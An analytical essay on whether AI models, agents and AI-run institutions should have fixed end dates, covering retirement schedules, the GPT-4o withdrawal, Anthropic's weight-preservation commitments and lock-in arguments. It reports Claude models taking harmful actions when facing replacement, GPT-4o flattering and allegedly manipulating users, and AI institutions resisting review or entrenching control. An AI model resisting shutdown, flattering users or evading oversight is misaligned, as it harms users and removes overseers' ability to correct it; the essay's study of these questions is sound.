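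Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives to achieve thick identification. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, and an A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Over time, each surviving A-corp would act like a single agent with consistent goals. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that the law could confiscate an A-corp's assets, because they would be listed under its name.

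The prediction about goals rests on economic reasoning, not on observation of such companies. If it is right, managers who admit only like-minded AIs would shut out the newcomers who might notice a shared mistake. In March's simulation, an organisation stopped learning once everyone in it agreed.

An end date could still apply to something definite in an A-corp, which would have a registered owner, its own assets and a certificate that the law could stop recognising. But the AIs would survive the end of the A-corp, and the owner could register another the next day with the same models and notes, much as the Second Bank of the United States carried on under a Pennsylvania charter.

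## How AI models are retired now

Developers set end dates for public access to a model's weights, but not for other parts of an AI system. Retirement almost never means deleting the model, as Caswell reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026), and some models disappear from an app but keep running behind the scenes.

### The published life cycle

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes four states. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates and may be deprecated later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has set a retirement date and recommends a replacement. Requests to a retired model fail with an error message. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It also emails customers who use the model through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

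Anthropic has recently given customers little more than the minimum notice before retiring a model. Every retirement announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, which is less time than Texas spends reviewing a state agency. By contrast, customers had 189 days' notice before Claude Opus 3 retired in January 2026.

OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated or shut down. It promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. But GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 got only three months' notice in October 2026, and OpenAI's list of shutdown dates does not include a reason.

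Companies that rent out other developers' models may set their own retirement dates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps models that joined its Bedrock service before 7 September 2026 for at least 12 months, according to *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. For models added later, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days. A model can therefore be retired on one platform and remain available on another. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked Google why one Google page gave the model an end date of 20 October 2026 while another said no date had been announced.

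Developers give customers notice before retiring a model, but they rarely set its length of service in advance. For active models, Anthropic gives only an earliest retirement date. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, will not retire before 9 November 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date on 15 October 2026 and is still active. These dates set a minimum term, not the maximum that a term limit would set. After that, a model stays available until the developer decides to retire it, much as an ordinary statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it.

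Retirement becomes planned turnover only once it is announced, because the model will then stop unless the developer changes its mind. By then the developer knows which model it is removing and what it thinks of that model. A few schedules come closer to a general rule. Oracle's *Model Retirement Dates (Dedicated Mode)* ties the retirement of some models made by Cohere to the release of their first replacement, and the old model stays available for at least six months after that.

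### How long models serve

Times in the table run from the date in the model's name, or from its release date if the name has none, and are rounded to the nearest month. The dates come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud's *Model versions* and Oracle, except the end date of the oldest GPT-4o version, which comes from Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). All the dates are for access by other companies' software.

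| Model | Developer | Start | End of access | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Anthropic | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
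| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 |
| GPT-4o, oldest version | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 17 June 2025 | Not before 16 October 2026 | At least 16 |
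| Command R+ (August 2024 version) | Cohere, on Oracle's cloud | 14 November 2024 | 10 July 2026 | 20 |

Measured from the date in each model's name, Anthropic's 2024 models lasted between 12 and 25 months. The 2025 models retired so far lasted 12 to 14 months, about half a term in the US House of Representatives. The actual service lives may be slightly shorter, because the date in a name can be a little earlier than the public release.

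Models can leave a consumer app much sooner than they leave the API. GPT-5.1 will last 17 months in the API, but it left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four months after the date in its name, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Short terms are a weaker safeguard than they look, because a fault that training put into the weights is present for the whole term. Some faults also take more than a year to attract serious attention, and by then the model may have been retired and replaced.

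### Why developers retire models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of offering models publicly rise roughly in line with the number of models. A model can answer only while its weights are loaded in the memory of specialised chips, so a developer that wants quick answers has to reserve chips for each model even when few people are using it. Suppose a developer offers 20 models and each needs at least 500 chips at quiet times. The 15 oldest would take up 7,500 of the 10,000 chips even if they received only 2 per cent of all requests. Anthropic retires old models to free such capacity for new ones.

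*Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the cost explanation for retiring models by pointing out that OpenAI offers something like 100 models through its API. Cost explains why a developer stops offering an old model to everyone at the usual price, but it is a weaker reason for refusing customers who would pay the full cost. OpenAI sometimes lets developers buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

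Because capacity drives the schedule, a model's term depends on how many people still use it and how soon the next one is ready, rather than on how many errors it makes. Developers will therefore retire a sound model that few people use, but may keep a faulty one that earns a lot of money.

Quick replacement is also a weak check because the same company trains the old model, sets its retirement date, and builds and tests its successor. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5 is more like a president being succeeded by a party colleague than by someone from another party. If the company's tests missed a fault in the old model, they will probably miss it in the new one, which may have inherited the fault by training on the old model's outputs.

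Customers provide some outside checking because they can compare the two models on their own work, as both companies advise, or switch to a competitor. But a customer with 60 days to move a refund system will mostly check that refunds still work and is unlikely to look for rare faults.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. At the GPT-5 launch, staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

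Users protested within hours. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend" (Lai, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). Within days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

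GPT-4o did not handle every conversation after it returned. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a chat about sensitive or emotional subjects, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu treats this as a change to the model while it was still in service. In effect, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from the role that some users valued most.

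On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now had the qualities users had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

Campaigners disputed the figure. In one petition, they argued that the system kept moving users to GPT-5, so that they had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The objection matters because defaults affect how many people use a product. If 5 per cent of users pay and only they can choose the old model, then 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who had a choice, which is still a small minority but 20 times the share that OpenAI quoted.

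OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 641 days after its launch. Companies and universities could still use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Users kept their old conversations, which OpenAI moved to newer models.

Supporters kept campaigning, and on 28 February more than 30 of them held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. By 11 October a petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, while one asking OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research had 472. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a public promise not to delete them. 量子位 notes that supporters first asked for the model's return and later asked only for its preservation, and that OpenAI had not responded.

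The API versions ended later and one at a time. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. In April it announced that the oldest version, from the day of the launch, would end on 23 October. Customers using that version had six months' notice, while people who had confided in the model every day in ChatGPT had two weeks. The last two versions are due to end on 14 January 2027.

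### Why users wanted it back

Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and agreed on categories. About 13 per cent of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work, such as a creative business built around its quirks. About 27 per cent described attachment to it as a friend or companion, and 6 per cent described both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

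Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a protest about rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. The difference in rights language is suggestive, but complaining about a lost choice is already close to talking about rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the many users who accepted GPT-5 or never noticed the change.

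Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them using written rules. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent (a post could have two reasons). Only 2.3 per cent of all the usable posts were mainly about switching to something else.

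Users outside the English-speaking campaign reacted similarly. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments. One Japanese user had cried all morning over a lost friend. An English-language user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

### Whether the retirement corrected a fault

GPT-4o's best-known fault was flattery. It was at its worst after an update in April 2025, when the model praised almost anything users said and went along with plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI restored an earlier version within days and admitted that the answers had been overly supportive and insincere. It first tried to replace GPT-4o more than three months later.

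Critics thought the problem extended beyond one update. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven lawsuits filed that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports one critic's argument that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

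That argument goes too far if it implies that every popular incumbent is faulty. People also protest when they lose a good tool, and some of the posts in Lai's study came from people whose work depended on the model. The argument is still useful as a warning that users' affection is poor evidence that a chatbot is good for them, since flattery also produces affection.

Better evidence would come from testing the old and new models on the same conversations. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, but it was judging its own product. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, concluded that empathy was not what had changed, although campaigners had called the newer models cold and "soulless". If that is right, users were missing something else, possibly the old model's constant agreement.

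OpenAI then made the successors somewhat more like GPT-4o. It wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth is not flattery, and a setting that people choose for themselves is less worrying than a model that flatters everyone. But a successor can evidently acquire its predecessor's traits because the same customers ask for them, even if it inherits nothing through training.

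The retirement therefore probably removed one source of flattery, but OpenAI cited low use and the improvements in newer models as its reasons. By that logic, an equally flattering model with more loyal users would have stayed longer.

The reversal kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another 190 days. If flattery was part of what attached people to the model, that fault helped protect it from removal. As with the licensed barbers, a small group with a lot to lose spoke up while most users had little reason to. OpenAI did not give way the second time, although posting under the hashtag peaked in February 2026. By then most people had used the new default for six months, so the company risked much less by refusing.

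### The case against retiring models

Anthropic lists the drawbacks of retiring models, starting with the loss to users who value a particular one. Some of those users are businesses, many of which "fine-tune" a model by training it further on their own data. When OpenAI shuts down a model, the fine-tuned versions of it shut down too. According to Digital Matters, six of the seventeen entries due to end on 23 October 2026 were fine-tuned models, and existing customers can start new fine-tuning only until 6 January 2027. After that, they cannot rebuild lost versions on OpenAI's self-service platform.

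When a model is retired, researchers lose the ability to repeat exactly the work they did with it. Wu sorted the #keep4o posts with GPT-4o mini, and the AgingBench tests of agents' memories used it too. GPT-4o mini will be retired on 14 January 2027, and after that nobody can rerun either study exactly without special access. Wu notes that the last fixed version of GPT-4o in the API dates from November 2024, and that OpenAI never published a fixed version of the later model that campaigners knew. Outsiders can already no longer test how much that later model flattered people compared with its successors.

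Retirement may also harm the models. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of its concerns, because nobody knows whether a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company also reports that, in tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

Fiora Starlight (2026) makes the strongest objection to retirement in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group whose founders had not reviewed it. The essay opens with a passage in which Claude Opus 4, describing the prospect of ending, wrote of "a tightening" and "a pulling-back". Starlight argues that many models, especially the older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement, so retiring them is disrespectful. Newer models express less aversion, but Starlight suspects that this is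 a harmful psychological adaptation to an unhealthy relationship with the company that made them. Starlight also argues that retiring models makes future ones harder to align, meaning harder to train to act reliably on good values.

The evidence is mostly what models write when asked about being retired, and their answers depend on how the question is worded and how the model was trained. Starlight's explanation for the newer models also makes it harder to test the claim that retirement harms models. If strong aversion shows that retirement harms them and weak aversion shows that it already has, then no answer a model could give would count against the claim. Testing it would require other evidence, such as measurements inside the model that don't depend on what it says about itself.

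### Anthropic's commitments

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses heavily in-house from then on. Before retiring a model, staff interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models, though Anthropic does not promise to act on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

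Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. In its interview, it expressed interest in continuing to write about subjects it chose. Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to post weekly essays for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them. Opus 3 remains available to paying users of Anthropic's app, and to others through the API on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models, partly because of the cost. It also acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview and on whether the model trusts the company.

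Opus 3 is thus formally retired but still answers requests, which does not fit Anthropic's definition of a retired model. It was also an easy case, chosen because many users and researchers, including Anthropic's own staff, were fond of it. Popularity is a reasonable way to choose which model to study or enjoy, but the GPT-4o campaign shows why it is a bad way to decide which model deserves a longer term.

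### Ended or dormant

If a model's weights survive, retirement looks more like dormancy than an ending. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, saying that preservation avoids "irreversibly closing any doors" because the company could make the models available again. On this view, Starlight's objection is to a pause of unknown length. A mistaken retirement is also easy to undo. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it.

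Dormancy answers only part of the objection. Nobody is obliged to restart a preserved model, and if nobody does, the model has ended for its users. Even a model restarted after five years would not return to the same conversations or the same work, because the people who relied on it will have found something else. Preserved weights would still be very useful to researchers, who could examine the model if a fault came to light years later, provided the developer gave them access.

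In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom thinks that Anthropic has promised to keep too many models' weights. If developers discovered that a released model could help someone build biological weapons, keeping its weights might be reckless, because a thief could steal them or an AI might copy them out. Haggstrom also rejects keeping weights to discourage models from resisting shutdown, arguing that a company that must set its policies to avoid provoking a model should never have released that model. This is a good reason for caution about the next release, but it does not settle what to do about models already in use, for which a promise that is easy to keep may still help. Anthropic's announcement gives no evidence that the promise changes how models behave.

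One reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested a compromise. The developer would move a dangerous model's weights to a secure, offline facility, let safety researchers study them there for a time, and then permanently delete the weights on a set date.

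## Does the argument for turnover carry over to AI agents and AI-run institutions?

Developers withdraw most AI models within two and a half years, but an AI system could do the same job for much longer. When a refund agent's model is retired, its successor can take over the instructions, records and spending limits the same day, so the role can continue. Ending the role would take a separate rule, like a president's term limit or a charter's sunset clause. The argument for such a rule has five premises.

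1. Long-serving incumbents keep errors that nobody else can remove.
2. AI incumbents could stay indefinitely.
3. A fixed end date works where review of the incumbent fails.
4. Successors would differ enough from the incumbent to lack its errors.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost of losing good incumbents and of risky handovers.

Operators can copy an AI exactly, which they cannot do with a person. An AI incumbent could therefore more plausibly stay, but its successor would also be less likely to differ from it.

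### Errors that nobody else can remove

An operator can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in an afternoon, whereas nobody can edit a judge's views. Developers can also retrain a model or amend its constitution, the document that sets out how they want it to behave. An article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, counts this as an advantage because developers can regularly update a constitution to reflect what people outside the company want. If a system is so easy to revise, replacing it looks wasteful.

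But revision requires someone who notices the error, has access to the system and wants to fix it. The Lawfare article also warns that biased groups could capture AI constitutions. Suppose a city uses an AI to allocate school places, and officials write its instructions to favour the districts where they live. Anyone with access could correct this in an hour, but the people with access benefit from the error, so it lasts as long as they keep control.

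An error can also consist of many decisions that each looked right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, describes such a case, drawing on work by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. People might hand one task after another to AI systems that do it better, and so lose control of their governments and economies without ever deciding to give it up. No single instruction would be wrong, so an operator would have nothing obvious to edit. An end date would at least force someone to look at the whole arrangement.

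### Whether an AI incumbent could stay

*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Rulers also lose power because of foreign armies, new technologies that favour other values, and soldiers or officials who stop obeying. If loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a regime would no longer depend on people who might refuse, which would be a bigger change than ending ageing.

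The paper also describes how an institution could keep its goals from drifting by storing them in one or more AI minds. Whenever a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it the relevant facts and ask for a ruling. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. Less experienced AIs would supervise those that did the daily work.

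Majority votes would remove random drift. If 11 systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of drifting, the chance that at least six drifted would be about one in 170,000. But if all 11 started with the same mistake, they would vote unanimously for the wrong answer. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that an institution very afraid of change could even stop all philosophical inquiry that might lead it to reconsider its goals.

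The paper does not claim to rule out every source of drift, and it expresses more confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth than for trillions of years in space. MacAskill goes further in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), arguing that AI-enforced institutions are among several lasting changes that are fairly likely within our lifetimes, though he writes in a summary of the essay that he is not very confident of this.

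In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but he says it "consistently rots". Many immortal AIs could also compete with one another, so none would be sure of keeping its position.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) had already imagined minds that wear out without dying. It describes an economy of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains that owners can copy and run at different speeds. In a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson expects most ems to be copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Those that continue have a useful career of perhaps a century of subjective time, which would take about five weeks in real time at 1,000 times human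 speed. They must then retire to a slower speed, and copies of new scans of young people replace them.

Hanson's *Why Does Software Rot?* (2016) hypothesizes that brains, software and species that adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. If so, an em (an emulated human brain) that had spent decades mastering one kind of work would become too rigid for the next.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disputes this for software. He argues that programmers have learned to test their code and track every change, so that updates improve it. His examples are the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, which programmers have patched heavily for decades and which still run much of the internet. Hanson replies that such systems last because their basic design never had to change. The more people build on a design, the harder it becomes to alter, and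 when a new problem needs a different design, programmers usually start again. In a 2025 podcast, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, Hanson still argued that large programs inevitably rot.

The hypothesis has mixed support when applied to current AI. Neural networks that keep training can lose some of their ability to learn, but developers stop training most models once they are released, and agents' memories decline at very different rates. *The Age of Em* also assumed that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, and progress in AI has since made that assumption outdated. Hanson's point about design may apply best to the organisation around an AI. An agency that has used one system for ten years will have fitted its forms, contracts and staff to it, and will have to change all of them to replace it.

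If Hanson is right, permanent lock-in is less likely, because a rigid incumbent will eventually perform badly and lose to a rival. That weakens the case for an end date where rivals exist. A tax office has no rivals, so it could keep using a rigid system for years, just as some courts kept judges who had slowed down.

The case for end dates also doesn't depend on incumbents lasting a million years, since a harmful agency that lasts 30 years is bad enough. And a short period of control can grow into a long one, which MacAskill (2025) calls "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. Suppose an incumbent uses ten secure years to secure a further period, then uses that period to secure another, and so on. If each period is half as long as the one before, control lasts 20 years in total. If each is nine-tenths as long, it lasts 100 years, and if each is at least as long as the last,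 it never ends. An end date is therefore more useful early, before the incumbent has secured much extra time.

### Whether a date works where review fails

Suppose auditors examine an AI-run agency every two years, and each audit has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular fault. If the audits are independent, five of them over ten years have about an 83 per cent chance of finding it, so an end date adds little. But if the auditors always rely on the agency's own records and the records don't show the fault, all five audits will miss it.

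An end date that allows renewal has part of the same weakness, because legislators who see nothing wrong will renew the agency. The date helps only if they suspect a fault they can't prove, since the agency's supporters must then win a vote to keep it. Only a term without renewal guarantees the end of an agency with a fault nobody suspects, and it ends every sound agency too.

It is also unclear why an AI institution strong enough to resist review would accept a fixed end date. Part of the answer is that it's easier to check whether a date has passed than whether an institution is at fault, as the history of presidential term limits suggests. With a known date, opponents can plan to act together, though they may still lack the power to switch the institution off.

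Legislators can also set an end date before anyone has a reason to fight it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that almost all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. Once it becomes clear who might gain great power from AI, those people will resist any limit. Similarly, an agency that does not exist yet has no suppliers or clients to defend it.

Hanson's worry about central power applies here too. MacAskill wanted institutions strong enough to limit competition between value systems, so that humanity could reflect before making permanent choices. Hanson thinks institutions this powerful could themselves freeze values. An office that could shut down every AI institution in the world on schedule would be a very powerful incumbent. This is less of a concern if many legislatures grant and end charters separately, since one legislature's mistake would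 not bind the rest.

### Whether the successor would be any different

Even a loyal human heir differs from the person who chose them. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An AI institution can avoid such change by starting another copy of the same weights. A rule that retired one AI without restricting its successor might therefore change nothing. Even a new model may inherit its predecessor's faults if it trains on that model's outputs.

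Lawmakers could require the successor to come from another developer. This is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the incumbent and its rival each decide 5 per cent of cases wrongly. A switch looks pointless, but the result depends on how far their errors overlap:

- If their errors are independent, the rival will repeat only one in 20 of the incumbent's mistakes. The switch introduces as many new errors as it removes, but it stops the same people from being wronged again and again.
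- If the rival shares four in five of the incumbent's errors, most of the people whom the old system wronged will get the same wrong answer again.

Overlap between the two systems' errors also affects how many of the incumbent's mistakes reviewers can find by comparing their decisions. If the decisions are simple approvals and refusals, two systems with independent errors will disagree on 9.5 per cent of cases, and the incumbent will be wrong in about half of those, so reviewers could find nearly all its mistakes by checking the disagreements. If the systems share four in five of their errors, they will disagree on only 2 per cent of cases, and reviewers will find only a fifth of the mistakes. Whoever chooses the successor should therefore look at which cases each candidate gets wrong as well as how many.

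A successor different enough to lack the old system's errors may also lack its strengths, so better error correction usually makes the handover riskier.

### The case for keeping a good system

If an AI system already does what it should, replacing it can only make things worse. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that some people might prefer to give control to an AI that mostly shared their values and would "never have to do an imperfect hand-over again". The alternative is an imperfect transfer of control from each human generation to the next. If every handover had a 2 per cent chance of installing a harmful successor that nobody could remove, the chance of avoiding such a successor would be 82 per cent over ten handovers and 36 per cent over 50.

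Some commitments are also valuable only if they last. The paper's examples include basic human rights and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. If such a ban came up for renewal every 20 years, its opponents could end it by winning once.

An end date could also ruin some bargains. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China agree, before either has built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each side prefers a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. If the agreement lapsed after 20 years, the winner would have no reason to renew it, because the loser would have nothing left to offer. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) argues that deals of this kind must happen early or never.

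Replacement may also harm the AI itself, as Anthropic acknowledges. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what "death" means for a digital being that can split into several copies and be restored from stored weights.

These are good reasons to keep a system that is known to be good, but an operator can only estimate how likely that is. Let s be the chance that the incumbent is sound. Let c be the chance that a handover replaces a sound incumbent with a faulty one, and m the chance that it replaces a faulty incumbent with a sound one. A handover makes it more likely that the role is in good hands only if

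(1 − s)m > sc.

It must be more likely to remove a fault than to introduce one. In the table, c is assumed to be 2 per cent.

| Chance that the incumbent is sound (s) | Share of faulty incumbents that a handover must fix (m) |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 2% |
| 90% | More than 18% |
| 95% | More than 38% |
| 99% | Impossible, even if it fixes every fault |

Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a system is sound should keep it, while someone who is 90 per cent sure should replace it if handovers fix at least one in five faulty incumbents. Most disagreement about end dates comes from differences in this confidence. The most confident people are often those who built the system, and they usually rely on their own tests.

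Confidence in an AI system should also fall with time if nobody revises it. Suppose a system is 99 per cent likely to be sound at first, and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that changes in the world make its rules harmful. After ten years the chance that it is still sound is 73 per cent, and a handover is then worthwhile even if it fixes only about 5 per cent of faulty systems. This is a reason to prefer a term of several years to a very short term or no limit.

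*AGI and Lock-in* also considers a middle course, an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes. Such an institution works like a law that stays in force until it is repealed, so Thomas Jefferson's point about obstructed votes applies to it too.

### Who has proposed end dates

Few people seem to have proposed end dates for AI authority, and most of the clear proposals come from MacAskill. His *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) recommends that every major new law or institution include a clause requiring reauthorisation after, for example, 20 years. His reason is that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at every task) could enforce commitments indefinitely. The essay cites Jefferson's letter to Madison in support.

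MacAskill thinks end dates suit questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AIs should have and how to use resources in space. End dates might also suit the governance of a project to build AGI. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* applies the idea to a national project to build superintelligence. By the same reasoning, a ban on catastrophic weapons should not lapse, because people already know enough to want it. MacAskill warns that the essay's suggestions have had little scrutiny and that many are probably misguided.

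MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries founded it under interim agreements. After five years they began to negotiate definitive ones, which took effect four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat shows that an end date can make an agreement easier to reach, but it is not an example of repeated turnover, because lasting terms replaced the interim ones.

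Other proposals would tie rules to events. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limiting claims on resources in space. The limits could be temporary, or start only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. They point out that the last significant international agreement on space had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. MacAskill's *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026) proposes that an expert panel confirm when AI progress has passed a defined threshold. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and call an international convention.

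These proposals limit the laws and institutions that people create around AI, so they would limit an AI's authority only if one of those laws or institutions had granted it. *Cognitive Silicon* (Haryanto and Lomempow, 2025) proposes a more direct limit. It describes a hypothetical computer of 2035 in which each AI would have an identity that nobody could clone and would die because of the physical limits of its hardware. Haryanto and Lomempow think current AI lacks the limits on copying and lifespan that shaped human thought. They developed the design in conversations with two chatbots and have not built it. Hardware failure would also be as poor a way to schedule turnover as human death.

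### A benefits agency with a ten-year charter

Suppose a state sets up an agency where AI agents decide 200,000 disability benefit claims a year, under a charter that runs for ten years from January 2028. The charter has to specify what ends when it expires.

| Part of the agency | What happens at the end | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide claims, with its passwords and budget | Ends | This is the power that the charter limits |
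| Past decisions | Stay in force, and claimants can still appeal | People have planned their lives around them |
| Original case files | Pass to the successor | The successor can find and correct old mistakes |
| The agents' notes and summaries | Go to an archive that the successor may consult but not copy | They may contain the old errors |
| The models' weights | Stay with the developer, and investigators get access | Someone may need to find out what caused a fault |

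The state still has to decide claims the day after the agency's charter expires. If all the human caseworkers have left, legislators will have to renew the charter however badly the agency has done. The charter should therefore reserve one claim in 20, chosen at random, for human caseworkers. That is 10,000 claims a year, enough work for about 40 caseworkers deciding 250 each. This costs more than automating every claim, but it keeps trained people who could expand the human service or check a successor's work.

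It also produces evidence outside the agency's control. For each of those 10,000 claims, the agents would record the decision they would have made, without seeing the caseworker's. From the eighth year, a system from another developer would do the same. An independent review office would examine the disagreements. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so a disagreement only marks a claim for closer study.

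A simple audit could miss a serious fault. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 random claims near the end of the charter. If the error rate is about 5 per cent, they can measure it to within about one percentage point. But suppose the agency wrongly refuses nearly everyone with a condition that accounts for one claim in 500. The sample will contain only about four of those claims, while the caseworkers would have seen about 160 in eight years. If the caseworkers had approved most of them and the agents had refused nearly all, the pattern would be obvious.

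The legislature should decide on renewal in a vote on this charter alone. The agency and its developer could give evidence, but the review office would choose which cases to study. Legislators will probably use AI to summarise that evidence, and those tools should come from companies with no stake in the result. The office should also interview people who were refused benefits and did not appeal, because disabled claimants may have as little influence on the vote as the customers of licensed barbers.

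The term could be measured in years, decisions or changes in the world. Years are the hardest to dispute, but an AI agency may do far more in one year than in another. Suppose the charter ended after 2 million decisions, which is ten years' work at the original rate. If the state added housing and unemployment claims in the third year and the total rose to a million a year, the charter would end after about three and a half years. The earlier end makes sense because a fault would now affect five times as many people each year. But the agency could stretch its term by counting several decisions as one.

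MacAskill suggests that a term could also be measured in computation. This would capture how much "subjective" time an AI had experienced, but a more efficient agency could make more decisions before its term ended. It could also buy decisions from an outside company whose computation did not count toward the limit.

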